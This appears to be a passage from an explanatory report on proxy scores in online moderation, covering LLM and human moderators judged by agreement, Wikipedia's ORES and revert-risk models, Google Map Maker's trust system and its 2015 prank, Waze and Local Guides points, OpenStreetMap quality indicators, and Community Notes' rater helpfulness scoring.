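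Developers can also keep the disagreement in the labels, for example by training a model to predict what share of people would call a comment toxic. The platform still has to decide what to do with a comment that 55% of people are predicted to call toxic. In another method, called jury learning, moderators choose whose views the model should follow. The Stanford research institute HAI reports that moderators chose juries that were more diverse than the full set of annotators, and that this changed 14% of decisions about toxicity. Someone still has to decide who should be on the jury, but a majority vote also favours some people's views, usually without anyone having chosen whose.

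### Language models as moderators

A large language model can apply a written policy without first training on thousands of labelled posts. Researchers still usually judge it by its agreement with human labels, and the results depend heavily on the task.

*SpecEval* (2025) compared people and models as judges of whether chatbots' answers followed their developers' published rules. Each human rater agreed with the model judges, on average, at least as well as with the other humans. The comparison covered only 60 answers. Most of them followed the rules, which lowered every kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance), so the researchers relied on the differences between kappas instead of their size.

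*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) tested 12 models on rating replies to hateful posts and found that they did much worse. It used three prompting methods and four measures of quality, and none of the 144 combinations of model, prompt and measure produced a kappa above 0.20. When prompted to reason step by step, many models gave every reply the same score. Bigger models were not consistently better. For some measures, the models ranked the replies in roughly the same order as people did, so they may be more useful for sorting replies than for scoring them. Whether a reply is "suitable" is probably a vaguer question than whether it breaks a written rule.

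Agreement also depends on which posts the researchers count. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) checked its automatically derived labels against the majority view of five annotators, excluding posts that the majority marked "uncertain". This is a sensible way to test labels on clear cases, but a platform also has to handle the unclear posts, where agreement will probably be lower.

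The choice of annotators can matter as much. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) studied models set up to moderate from different ideological positions. On one dataset, at least two versions of Llama-3.1-70B disagreed on the label for 96% of the items. Versions agreed more with others from the same ideological group (average kappa 0.56) than with those from other groups (0.39). The gap was smaller for a smaller Llama model (0.58 against 0.48), so a more capable model may follow a political viewpoint more closely. A company that tests its moderator only against like-minded annotators could give a partisan system a high score.

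### Wikipedia's edit-scoring models

Wikipedia is a good place to study automatic moderation because its edits, and most decisions about them, are public. Anyone can edit most articles, and changes appear immediately. Volunteers called patrollers look for bad edits and undo ("revert") them. At ten edits a minute, checking the 290,000 edits made each day across all languages would take 483 hours. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) describes a service that scores edits by how likely they are to be damaging. A reasonably good model can cut the patrollers' work by about 90% while still showing them almost all of the most blatant vandalism.

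Volunteers labelled edits to train ORES, using a tool that hid who had made each edit, so they couldn't mark an edit down because its author was new. They also recorded whether a damaging edit seemed to be an honest mistake. The developers could then build separate models for damage and good faith, which let patrollers treat a confused beginner differently from a vandal.

Published figures for one English Wikipedia model show why simple agreement with the labels is a poor way to judge it. Of 19,445 labelled edits, 743 were damaging. The model matched the label 94.6% of the time, but calling every edit harmless would have matched it 96.2% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, correctly ranks the model higher, at about 0.41 compared with 0 for calling every edit harmless.

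Like user reports, the score is much better for choosing what to review than for deciding what to undo. To catch 75% of damaging edits, patrollers had to check about 12% of all edits, and nearly four in five of those were harmless. A volunteer on Spanish Wikipedia nevertheless built PatruBOT, which automatically reverted edits above a certain score. The threshold was too low, and confused editors complained. Other volunteers collected its mistakes, and an administrator blocked the bot. Its successor uses a higher threshold.

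ORES also made errors that can't be diagnosed from an overall score. The Italian model treated "ha", which means "has" in Italian, as laughter. Patrollers found the problem by grouping false alarms by theme. The developers also tested for bias by rescoring edits as if anonymous users had made them all. One type of model then flagged nearly every edit, while another still separated good edits from bad.

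### When reverts become labels

Newer models learn directly from reverts. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) trained language models to predict which edits would be reverted. Reverts provide plentiful labels without a labelling campaign, even in languages with too few volunteers to run one. But a revert shows only that someone noticed an edit and undid it, so the labels are wrong for false sentences that nobody noticed and for useful edits that an impatient patroller undid.

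An automatic flag affects which edits people notice. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) measured this on 23 language editions of Wikipedia, where a tool put coloured flags on edits whose ORES scores passed certain thresholds. They compared edits just below and just above each threshold. These should be almost equally good, so the flag probably causes any jump in reverts at the threshold.

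The chance of a revert jumped from about 6% to 17% at the "maybe damaging" threshold and from about 25% to 47% at "likely damaging". At "very likely damaging" it rose from about 73% to 80%, although some bots also reverted edits automatically at that threshold.

If developers trained a new model on those reverts, it could learn that edits just above the lowest threshold were three times as likely to be damaging as nearly identical edits just below it. It would then give similar edits higher scores, which would lead to more flags and reverts. TeBlunthuis and colleagues did not test retraining, so the strength of this loop is unknown. ORES was partly protected, more so than a model trained only on reverts, because its damage models learned from volunteers' labels and from edits by established editors that the developers assumed were harmless.

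The extra reverts may still have been correct. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also counted how often a third editor undid a revert, which suggests that the revert was a mistake. For unregistered users at the "likely damaging" threshold, the share of reverts undone fell from 3.1% without a flag to 2.8% with one, though this count misses bad reverts that no third editor noticed. If the flags led patrollers to real damage, the misleading labels are on the unflagged edits, where equally bad changes survived and would be labelled good.

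The flags had mixed effects on fairness. Patrollers tend to be suspicious of people who edit without an account, and of account holders who haven't written a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile. These are the average estimates at the "maybe damaging" threshold:

| Who made the edit | Reverted without a flag | Reverted with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered user | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Registered user | 4.6% | 14.3% |
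| Registered user without a user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Registered user with a user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

The flag narrowed the gap between unregistered and registered users from about 9 points to 5, mostly by drawing attention to registered users' bad edits. But it widened the gap between users without user pages and those with them from under 2 points to nearly 11. Even treating edits with the same score equally might not be fair, because ORES tended to overstate how damaging unregistered users' edits were.

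### The good newcomers who left

The number of reverts and the speed of removing vandalism don't measure the harm of discouraging well-meaning editors. English Wikipedia had 56,400 active editors in March 2007, after which the number began to fall. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, investigated whether the fight against vandalism was partly responsible.

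Researchers took 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011 and judged from their first edits whether they were trying to help. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, and the share who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. A decline in newcomers' intentions can't explain these changes, because the share trying to help stayed at roughly 80% from 2006 onwards.

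Newcomers whose edits had been reverted were less likely to stay, and a revert made with a semi-automatic tool was associated with a further drop, though this estimate is imprecise. When newcomers tried to discuss a revert on an article's talk page, people who had used Huggle, a program for judging edits quickly, replied only 7% of the time, compared with 56% in 2010 for editors who had reverted by hand.

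This is good evidence that efficient vandalism control drove some useful people away, but first-session reverts can't explain the whole decline. Even if every newcomer reverted in early 2007 had quit and all the others had stayed at the 2006 rate, about 21% would have remained, but only 11.7% did. Deleted articles, later reverts and automated warnings may explain some of the rest. TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill repeated the analysis on hundreds of wikis hosted by Wikia and reproduced only some of the findings, so what happened on Wikipedia doesn't necessarily happen in other communities.

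### What Wikipedia uses now

Wikipedia is moving from ORES's damage and good-faith models to "revert risk" models, which estimate how likely an edit is to be reverted. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers, had three of these models in production in 2026. One works in any language, another covers a set of supported languages, and the third scores edits to Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database of facts. The Foundation is also adding revert-risk filters to Wikipedias that never had the older models. Other editions still depend on the older scoring service, and a fault in February 2026 broke their recent-edit filters.

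A tool called Automoderator reverts edits without waiting for a person if their revert risk is above a threshold that each community sets. Chris Albon, who worked on such tools at the Foundation, recalls that Turkish Wikipedia chose about 0.985. If the scores are accurate, patrollers would have reverted at least 98.5% of those edits. The share that is vandalism may differ, because the model predicts what patrollers do, including their mistakes.

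Developers can test for this by asking someone to judge edits afresh. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) tested a new Wikidata model this way, and it beat ORES on both the community's own decisions and an experienced editor's labels. Only one editor supplied those labels, but the result suggests that the model had learned more than the habits of the people who revert edits. It was also fairer than ORES to anonymous and new users, though a simpler model that ignored who had made the edit was fairer still. Volunteers can use a tool called *ORES-Inspect* to examine edits that ORES scored as damaging but nobody reverted, and reverted edits that it scored as harmless.

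### The case for consistent labels

Consistency is a good reason to train automatic moderators on agreement despite these problems. If one moderator removes an insult and the next allows it, users can't learn what the rule forbids. A platform has to settle disputed questions somehow, and a majority label at least lets it apply the same answer to everyone. A model with fixed settings can also be more consistent than a person. Gordon and colleagues' annotators, for example, often contradicted themselves on difficult comments.

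A model's quality also depends on whose judgement it copies. If careful moderators have discussed the hard cases and can explain their decisions, a model that matches them may be much better than a rushed reviewer or no review at all. Without its imperfect filter, Wikipedia would have needed hundreds of extra hours of volunteer work a day or had more vandalism in its articles. A shared model can also be easier to correct than a large group of people. After Italian patrollers reported the problem with "ha", the developers removed it from one list of words, which corrected the model for every patroller who used it.

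## Edit counts, approvals and trust levels in map editing

Online maps receive more volunteer edits than experts can check, so the people who run them also rely on counts of edits and approvals. Surveyors can measure a road's position, which isn't possible for a judgement such as whether a joke is hateful. Maps therefore offer a rare chance to compare a proxy score with the accuracy it is meant to indicate.

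*A Comprehensive Framework for Intrinsic OpenStreetMap Quality Analysis* (Barron, Neis and Zipf, 2014) divides map quality into several parts, following international standards. Positional accuracy is how close the mapped coordinates are to the real ones. Completeness is how fully the map covers what exists, without adding things that don't. Missing roads lower the map's recall, and imaginary roads lower its precision. Up-to-dateness is how well the map reflects changes on the ground. Names, road types and speed limits also have to be right. How much each part matters depends on the user, since a map without footpaths may suit a lorry driver but not a walker.

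### How Google Map Maker decided whom to trust

Google launched Map Maker in 2008 to let the public add roads, parks and buildings to Google Maps, and volunteers mapped places with little public data, such as North Korea. According to Naked Security's *Peeing robot spoils the fun as Google temporarily unplugs map-editing tool* (2015), a new user's edits waited in a queue until a trusted mapper approved them. Once a user had enough approved edits, Google published their later edits automatically.

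In *Automatic Approval*, Chrazini (2012) asked on a Map Maker forum how to avoid waiting weeks for each edit. An experienced user replied that the system built up trust separately for each type of feature. According to this user, mappers earned the right to publish minor roads first and more important ones later. They lost trust while inactive, but a couple of approvals could restore it. These precautions are sensible, because someone who draws footpaths well may not understand motorway junctions, and the mapping rules kept changing.

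The record was only as reliable as the approvals behind it. Another user in the thread complained that Google's reviewers had begun to approve faulty edits and correct them afterwards without telling the mapper. As a result, the user said, new mappers would never learn the rules but would gain "massive amounts of trust". The same user knew of several local mappers who constantly made bad edits and were hardly ever reviewed. When volunteers tried to coach them, they saw little reason to listen because Google had approved their work. A third user admitted to approving edits and then fixing them too, because it was quicker than sending them back.

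These complaints come from a handful of people, but an example shows how the practice would damage the score. Suppose that a mapper needs 50 approvals and that reviewers reject every faulty edit. Someone who is right 95% of the time needs about 53 edits, and someone who is right 60% of the time needs about 83, so the careless mapper still qualifies, but later. If reviewers instead approve everything and fix the mistakes themselves, both mappers qualify after 50 edits with records that look identical, and the approvals no longer distinguish good mappers from bad ones. The map may be just as accurate either way, because somebody corrects the errors.

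### The prank that stopped Map Maker

In April 2015 people noticed that Google Maps showed Google's Android robot urinating on an Apple logo in a park near Rawalpindi, Pakistan. A few miles away, someone had written "Google review policy is crap" on the map. Google apologised and removed the pictures. In a statement reproduced in Search Engine Land's *After Several Public Google Maps Hacks, Google Forced To Suspend Map Maker* (2015), it blamed a recent large prank on "a strong user in our community". Naked Security inferred that this prank was probably the robot and that the person who drew it probably had automatic approval.

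Google did not explain in its statement exactly how the prank got through. It said it had suspended both automatic approval and user moderation, and then reviewed every edit manually. The backlog grew so fast that Google stopped accepting edits altogether on 12 May. A fake snowboarding shop called "Edwards Snow Den", which appeared at the White House that spring, came from a loophole in business listings rather than from Map Maker, and the shutdown did not close that loophole.

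Map Maker reopened in six countries on 10 August 2015 and in about 45 more later that month. According to Android Authority, a volunteer called a regional lead now had to approve every edit, and nobody could temporarily draw or reshape areas. AppleInsider's *Google reopens Map Maker with new safeguards to block controversial edits* reported that Google chose these leads for the quality of their past contributions. Google therefore still relied on people's records, but now used them to decide who could review edits rather than whose edits could skip review.

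In November 2016 Google announced that it would close Map Maker the following March, and it moved many of the features into Google Maps. Geoawesome's *Google is shutting down Maps Maker* speculated that volunteers had little left to add and that carmakers wanted tighter control over the data. The Map Room's *Google Map Maker Is Now Closed* noted that Google had been restricting the tools to fewer and fewer editors.

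### What the approvals had measured

A good record on Map Maker showed that reviewers had accepted a person's earlier edits. It was useful evidence that the person knew the rules and had behaved well so far, but it didn't show that the edits were accurate, because a reviewer might not know a street's name any better than the mapper did. It also showed little about how the person would behave without review, because mappers built their records on edits they knew somebody would check. Their reward for a good record was to escape those checks. Even a thousand approvals could not rule out a prank by someone who was tired of the rules or wanted to expose a weakness in them.

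The score also did not measure how much damage one bad edit could do. If trusted users made 100,000 edits and only one was a prank, trust would be justified 99.999% of the time, but that one edit could still embarrass Google around the world. Google still needed to trust users, since editing stopped within weeks after it suspended that trust. Checking a random sample of automatically published edits would have taken far less work than reviewing them all, and would have shown how trusted mappers behaved without supervision.

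*Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) examined a question-and-answer site for programmers where reviewers accept or reject edits to other people's posts. Of all the features studied, the share of a person's earlier edits that reviewers had accepted was most strongly associated with the next decision. The person's general reputation on the site was a less reliable guide, and acceptance did not rise steadily with it. Site operators can therefore use past approvals to predict what reviewers will do, but the correlation would also be strong if reviewers always made the same mistake.

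### Points and ranks on Waze and Local Guides

Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, gives its volunteer map editors a level from 1 to 6. A higher level lets them edit a larger area and change roads that senior editors have locked. Google's *View your map editor level* lists the number of edits required, and Waze's American guide gives the area for each level.

| Level | Edits required | How an editor is promoted | Radius of editable area |
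|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Everyone starts here | 1 mile |
| 2 | 3,000 | Automatically | 2 miles |
| 3 | 25,000 | Automatically | 3 miles |
| 4 | 100,000 | Approval by staff and senior volunteers | 4 miles |
| 5 | 250,000 | Approval by staff and senior volunteers | 4 miles |
| 6 | 500,000 | Approval by staff and senior volunteers | Whole country |

The American guide is more cautious about edit counts than the table, calling them a "proxy" for knowledge, skill and quality at levels 2 and 3 and warning that editors who do poor work may not be promoted even if they reach the required number. At level 4 and above, communication, mentoring and leadership matter more. Waze therefore relies on the count mainly where promotion gives an editor the least extra power, which limits the damage if the count is misleading.

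Waze counts edits by the number of road segments changed. An editor who corrects the spelling of a street name on ten segments gets credit for ten edits. Another who renames one long segment, changes its direction and road type, and adjusts 100 points along its curve gets credit for one. This method stops people from splitting work on a single segment into many edits, and Waze also credits changes to the same segment only once in 24 hours. But a small change to many segments adds far more to an editor's count than a thorough correction of one.

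Google's *View your map edits* adds that an editor can earn at most 150 edits per save. At that rate, 20 saves would be enough to reach level 2. Waze advises people who care about their totals to save more often, so the cap affects how often they save more than what they edit. Waze also uses throttling, which its *Map protection* describes as a response to cheats who gained points through massive edits, often with scripts. When somebody makes too many edits in a short time, the edits still appear on the map, but the person's count stops rising for a few hours. Volunteers can therefore use scripts for worthwhile corrections without being able to farm points. Throttling does little to stop pointless manual edits, because the limits are too high for most manual editing to reach.

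Local Guides, the programme to which Google directed Map Maker's contributors, rewards many more kinds of work. Google's *Local Guides points, levels & badging* lists 15 points for adding a road or place, 5 for an edit or a photo and 1 for a rating. A review earns 10 points, or 20 if it has more than 200 characters. At 250 points a contributor reaches level 4 and gets a badge that makes their contributions more noticeable. Thirteen long reviews are enough, as are 17 new roads, 50 edits or 250 ratings. A restaurant review of 201 characters earns more points than adding a missing road, and a contributor can easily lengthen a review without adding information.

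When Google introduced its ten levels, it said in *More Levels, and more ways to contribute for Local Guides* that contributions with more impact would earn more points. But points depend on the type of contribution, so a useful photo earns the same as a useless one. Google deducts points for content that breaks its rules, which forbid "unnecessary or incorrect edits", but somebody has to notice the content first. Around the time Map Maker closed, Google also let Level 5 Guides approve other people's edits to business listings, so a high score could bring this power as well as a badge.

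Evidence of gaming is mostly anecdotal. Search Engine Land's *Google’s Local Guide program* collected replies in which Local Guides answered questions about businesses without giving any information, and concluded that they wanted points and perks. This is plausible, since an answer earns one point, but a critic's collection of bad examples does not show how common they are, or whether people outside the programme write fewer of them. Some Guides may have thought that Google was asking them personally. *Hacks, Fakes, and Hot Takes* (Sanfilippo and Ocepek, 2025) studied how the programme governs "bad actors", and noted that Google asks Guides both to write reviews and to report fake ones, so the programme relies partly on people who earn points to catch others who abuse the points system.

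### Do more contributors make a better map?

OpenStreetMap, a free world map founded in 2004, usually publishes volunteers' edits without prior approval and relies on other volunteers to notice mistakes. Its supporters often cite Linus's law, a saying from open-source software that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". If the law holds for maps, the number of people who have edited an area is a proxy for the quality of its data.

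Muki Haklay, a geographer at University College London, compared OpenStreetMap with data from the Ordnance Survey, Britain's national mapping agency. Haklay reported that after four years of work by volunteers, mapped features were on average within about 6 metres of the official position, and about 80% of motorway objects overlapped in the two datasets. But the volunteers had covered only about 29% of England's area, and roughly a quarter of that consisted of lines without a full set of details such as names. A project that measured only the average error of the roads it had mapped would have missed these gaps.

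Haklay and colleagues then found that positions were more accurate where more people per square kilometre had contributed. OpenStreetMap welcomed this finding on its blog as support for Linus's law. But accuracy improved little beyond about 15 contributors, so the number of contributors can help distinguish a neglected area from a busy one but is little help in telling which of two busy areas is mapped more accurately.

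A simple calculation shows why the gain would shrink. Suppose that each contributor places a road with an error anywhere between 0 and 30 metres, all equally likely, and that the community always keeps the best position so far. After n contributors, the expected error is:

expected error = 30 metres ÷ (n + 1)

If contributors always keep the most accurate position so far, the expected error is 15 metres with one contributor, 5 metres with five and about 1.9 metres with 15. Another 15 contributors reduce it by less than a metre. If each person instead overwrites the previous position, the expected error stays at 15 metres however many people contribute. More contributors therefore make the map more accurate only if they can tell a better position from a worse one.

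A later computer simulation explored the same question with between 1 and 33 mappers moving around a grid of 400 features. In the main version, the mappers were drawn to features with large errors but not to blank spots. Accuracy followed a curve much like the real one (R² = 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match). As positions improved, mappers were less drawn to the remaining errors, which may be why real maps stop improving too. The simulated map was more accurate when the mappers were more skilled on average, or when their skill varied more, because a mixed group occasionally produced an excellent position.

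The match shows only that this process could have produced the curve, because the researchers chose the mappers' skill and the length of the simulation to fit Haklay and colleagues' results. The simulated mappers also changed a feature only when they could improve it, so the simulation left out vandalism and honest mistakes, which are the main reasons to doubt Linus's law.

Haklay and colleagues' comparison has a different limit, because the number of contributors may not explain all of the accuracy. Places with many contributors are often cities, which may also have better aerial photographs and more people who use the map and complain about it. Contributors also may not know the area. Barron and colleagues cite a finding that many edits in Istanbul came from people who mostly mapped places more than 1,000 kilometres away. They can trace a road from a photograph, but they are less likely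 to know its name or speed limit.

### Judging a map by its own history

Barron and colleagues built a tool that estimates quality from OpenStreetMap's edit history alone, because official maps can be expensive, restricted by licences or missing. One of its more than 25 indicators uses the total length of roads. Volunteers tend to map motorways first, then main roads, residential streets and finally tracks and paths. If the length of residential streets stops growing while people are still adding paths, the streets are probably almost complete. If all mapping stops at once, the volunteers may have left before finishing.

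Barron and colleagues judged San Francisco's street network to be possibly close to complete, because the mapped length of residential streets had been stable at about 1,790 kilometres since April 2012 while that of smaller roads kept growing. In Yaoundé, Cameroon, the mapped length rose in sudden steps with long gaps between them. This suggested bulk imports and hardly any active mappers, so they drew no conclusion about completeness. They warned that only a comparison with outside data could establish how complete a network was.

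Edit history is even less informative about positional accuracy. The tool compares each road junction with its earlier location, and in Madrid many junctions had moved by up to 15 metres in roughly the same direction. Somebody may have corrected roads traced from a misaligned aerial photograph, or used a misaligned photograph to move roads that were already in the right place, and the edit history would look the same either way.

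An unchanged feature is just as ambiguous, since it may be correct or nobody may have looked at it. Barron and colleagues suggest checking its surroundings. If people have recently edited everything around an old feature and left it alone, they have probably seen it and found nothing wrong. This is better than counting edits, which can mislead for technical reasons. Until 2011, a bug in one editing program increased the version numbers of features that nobody had changed. Moving a point along a road changes the road's shape but not its version number.

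Some of these indicators agree with external comparisons. Barron and colleagues cite studies of roads in England, Germany and Greece, which broadly found more detail and more accurate positions in cities with many contributors than in the countryside. This supports using the number of contributors as a rough guide to map quality. But two other studies found that features with more contributors did not necessarily carry more descriptive tags, such as names or opening hours. Barron and colleagues also found no evidence that people who had added thousands of points did better work than others. History-based indicators are therefore better suited to deciding where to look than to certifying that an area or a mapper is good.

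### The number on the profile page

OpenStreetMap has no levels like those on Waze, but each profile page shows a count labelled "Edits". This is the number of changesets, which are batches of edits uploaded together. In the forum discussion *Changeset count on user page*, volunteers argued about whether displaying the count creates a bad incentive. The person who started the discussion had met users who tried to "pull rank" because their count was high. Somebody who uploads every house separately can reach 100 changesets on the first day, while a person who uploads in large batches may need months. The count also includes changesets that other volunteers had to undo.

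Others defended the count as a useful first impression. One volunteer who checks suspicious edits said that someone with several thousand changesets should know the basics, while a beginner may not. This use is reasonable because the volunteer also looks at the edit itself. Treating the count as a rank is riskier, because mappers can then gain respect by splitting their uploads into more changesets without improving the map.

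The participants had trouble finding a better number. Counting individual changes would remove the advantage of splitting uploads, but mappers could still inflate their totals by moving points tiny distances or adding and removing tags needlessly. People who import large datasets already top such rankings. One proposal was to cap the displayed count at "99+", which would still identify beginners but give experienced mappers nothing to compete over. Another was an activity level that combined regular mapping, variety of edits and participation in discussions. This would be harder to inflate, but it would rate careful mappers lower if they rarely joined discussions.

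The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Contribution monitoring* separates measuring activity from judging whether contributions are good. A profile page that shows only an activity count makes this distinction easy to miss. The forum discussion contains no data on how many people pad their totals. The incentive to do so is probably weaker than on Waze, because higher totals on OpenStreetMap don't lead to formal promotion.

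### Vandalism detectors and reputation scores

*Establishing Trust in Crowdsourced Data* (Gheyas, Asghar and colleagues, 2025) reviews recent methods for finding vandalism on OpenStreetMap. Volunteers use OSMCha, which flags suspicious changesets and shows how many edits their author has made. Newer detectors learn from examples. One learned from edits that people had labelled by hand. It turns each user's editing history into a list of numbers, which are similar for people who edit in similar ways, and combines these with other information to classify edits. Another, Ovid, learned from vandalism that the community had flagged. It examines the details of a changeset and its author's past activity.

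Like Wikipedia's reverts, Ovid's labels leave out vandalism that nobody noticed. OSMWatchman, a third detector, avoids this by learning from fake vandalism that its developers inserted. They know every example is vandalism, but real vandals may behave differently. Gheyas and colleagues warn that all these methods may fail on new kinds of vandalism. A detector that gives much weight to a user's history could also miss someone like Map Maker's "strong user", whose history made them look trustworthy. Better detection alone would not solve the shortage of reviewers, since volunteers often already have more flagged edits than they can check.

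OpenStreetMap has no standard measure of a contributor's reliability. Gheyas and colleagues recommend public reputation scores, which they expect to encourage better work. Such scores could help volunteers decide whose edits to check first, and newcomers might learn faster from a score that reflected the accuracy of their edits. But some proposed measures instead reward mappers whose work others rarely change, so somebody could earn a high score by mapping remote places that nobody else visits.

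*Digital gazetteers* (2025), a review of databases of place names, describes a proposal to use trust as a proxy for the quality of volunteers' data. The proposal requires that users can find out how someone becomes trustworthy. This is fairer than Map Maker's system, whose users had to guess why their edits were still waiting for review, and it lets people challenge a bad rule. But it also shows anyone who wants a high score how to get one. As a compromise, Waze publishes what counts as an edit and how many edits each level requires, while keeping its throttling limits secret.

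## Scoring raters by how often they agree with other raters

People who rate fact-checking notes often have no solid evidence to check them against, and the platform has no list of correct ratings for comparison. Many systems therefore score raters by how often they agree with one another, and give more influence or better pay to those who agree more.

### Why agreement is a useful filter

Suppose careful raters each judge 80% of notes correctly and make their mistakes independently. Two of them will agree on 68% of notes, because they are both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. Someone who clicks at random will agree with a careful rater on 50% of notes. A saboteur who judges notes equally well but always gives the opposite answer will agree with a careful rater on only 32%. After enough ratings, a platform can tell these people apart by their agreement rates, without knowing the right answers.

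Scoring raters by how often they agree with each other is easy because the platform already has the ratings. But it works only while careful raters outnumber saboteurs, because if most raters reversed their answers, the careful ones would get low scores.

Community Notes began without such a filter. In the pilot, Twitter displayed the notes with the most "helpful" ratings, regardless of the raters' past behaviour (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*). Raters tended to approve notes by people on their own political side, so Twitter began requiring support from different viewpoints. It now also takes each rater's record into account.

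### When a majority is right

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that a majority is more reliable than a single person if people make their mistakes independently and each is right more than half the time. The majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If raters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time in a group of five and about 98% in a group of 25. In a large group, some raters can be less accurate than others as long as the average accuracy is clearly above one half. If raters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. With raters who are right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 25 is right only about 15% of the time.

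Independence is harder to achieve than accuracy, because raters read the same news and fall for the same tricks. Suppose one note in five contains a misleading detail, such as a genuine quotation with the wrong date. A typical rater judges 30% of these notes correctly and 80% of the others, so average accuracy is still 70%. But a majority vote of 25 raters gets only about 80% of notes right, instead of the 98% it would get if their errors were independent. Adding more raters won't help, because the majority of a larger crowd is even more likely to misjudge the misleading notes.

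Shared errors also distort the raters' scores. An expert who judges every note correctly will match this majority on about 80% of notes, while someone who falls for every trap but makes no other mistakes will match it on more than 99%. The platform would then give the person who is fooled more influence than the expert, whose judgments it needs most.

### Community Notes' rater helpfulness score

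X calculates how often a volunteer's ratings match the final verdicts on notes. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page of X's guide as it stood in September 2025, gives the formula:

rater helpfulness score = (s − 10h) ÷ t

Here t is the number of eligible ratings the person has made, and s is how many of them matched the final verdict. The penalty term, h, is the number of notes the person rated "helpful" that other raters across viewpoints overwhelmingly considered harassment or abuse. A rating can count towards h even if it isn't eligible for the rest of the formula.

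A rater with 9 matches in 12 eligible ratings has a score of 0.75. Endorsing one abusive note reduces it to (9 − 10) ÷ 12, or about −0.08. The rater would then need 27 matches in a row to get back above 0.66, the cut-off for full influence. X scores notes in two rounds, and the second excludes ratings by people below the cut-off.

A rating is eligible only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The person made it within 48 hours of the note's creation, because X publishes the rating data after that.
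- The note eventually received a verdict of "helpful" or "not helpful".
- The person made it before the note received its first verdict. If the verdict later flipped, ratings made before the latest flip are eligible.

Without the two time limits, anyone could get a perfect score by looking up old notes and copying their verdicts. The exception for flipped verdicts doesn't help copiers much, because a copied "helpful" rating would count against them if the verdict later became "not helpful". The time limits apply only to the rater's score, and late ratings still count towards a note's verdict.

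Raters must also have made at least 10 ratings on notes that at least five people have rated. If they write notes themselves, X takes the share of their notes that it published and subtracts five times the share that raters rejected. It disqualifies their ratings if the result is negative. For example, a writer with ten notes, of which four were published and one was rejected, has a result of 0.4 − 0.5, or −0.1.

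Mohammadi and colleagues point out that X changes its settings often, so these exact figures may become outdated. The score's weaknesses come from its design, so a small change in the numbers would not remove them.

One weakness of the 0.66 cut-off is that raters can reach it by luck. A rater who tosses a coin, and so matches about half the verdicts, has about a 19% chance of reaching it after 12 eligible ratings and a 5% chance after 30. A rater who tends to match 80% of verdicts has about a 93% chance after 12 and a 97% chance after 30. The cut-off is therefore much more reliable for raters with long records.

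A lazy rater can do better by approving every note than by tossing a coin. If 70% of the notes that receive a verdict end up as "helpful", this rater will score about 0.70 and pass without reading any of them. The penalty for approving abusive notes gives some protection, because one such approval among 50 eligible ratings would reduce the score to (35 − 10) ÷ 50, or 0.50. But a lazy rater who never encounters an abusive note would keep full influence.

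The score also leaves out the most disputed notes. Raters never reach a verdict on most notes, and ratings of those notes don't affect s or t. Only 12 of a rater's hundred ratings might be eligible, mostly on notes that people with different viewpoints could agree about. A score of 0.75 is therefore weak evidence of how well they judge the rest.

### The points needed to write notes

Rating Impact is a separate running total that determines who may write notes. Twitter introduced the requirement in 2022. New contributors start at zero and can write once they reach five. Under a rule that Social Media Today quotes, their total rises when they rate a note before it has a verdict and the verdict later matches their rating. It falls when they choose the opposite of the eventual verdict. The threshold was still five in X's 2025 documentation, which Mohammadi and colleagues cite.

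If each match adds one point and each miss removes one, a rater who matches 80% of verdicts will need about eight counted ratings on average to reach five points. Someone who rates by coin toss has about a 48% chance of reaching five points within the first 50 counted ratings. So the threshold delays careless raters more than it excludes them. The delay may still discourage most of them, because they would have to rate hundreds of notes to get 50 that receive a verdict.

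A total and a ratio can also give conflicting results for the same person. Somebody with 20 matches and 15 misses would have five points, enough to write notes, but their rater helpfulness score would be only 0.57, so X would leave their ratings out of the second round.

BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* quotes a later Community Notes announcement that the requirement had raised average note quality so much that existing contributors would have to meet it too. The improvement may well be real, since people who have rated notes have seen many good and bad examples. But if X measured quality by ratings, some of the improvement would have appeared even if the notes were no more accurate, because people who have shown that they can predict what raters like should be better at writing notes that raters like.

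### Honest ratings and winning ratings

X asks raters whether a note is helpful but rewards them for matching the final verdict. Suppose a rater thinks a note is helpful but expects a 70% chance that it will be rejected if it gets a verdict. If a match adds one point of Rating Impact and a mismatch subtracts one, the rater can expect to lose 0.4 points on average by honestly answering "helpful" and to gain 0.4 by dishonestly answering "not helpful".

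The rater can also skip the note, which avoids any risk to their rater helpfulness score. For someone with 9 matches in 12, an honest rating would lower the expected score from 0.75 to about 0.72, while a dishonest one would leave it at about 0.75. If the rater skips or lies, X never learns that somebody thought well of an unpopular note.

This conflict can arise even when raters know nothing about one another's politics. Suppose that 20% of notes are good, that final verdicts are always right, and that a rater judges 75% of notes correctly. When this rater likes a note, the chance that it is good is:

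(0.2 × 0.75) ÷ (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) = about 0.43

The rater will therefore match more verdicts by rejecting every note, including the ones that seem good. If half of all notes were good, the chance would be 75%, and the rater would match more verdicts by rating honestly. Rewarding agreement is safe only when a rater's own opinion is the best available guide to the verdict.

Raters earn credit only for ratings they make before they can see the verdict and before X publishes other people's ratings. This stops them from copying and makes guessing harder, but it can't prevent guessing, because people can often tell from a note's subject and tone how others will react.

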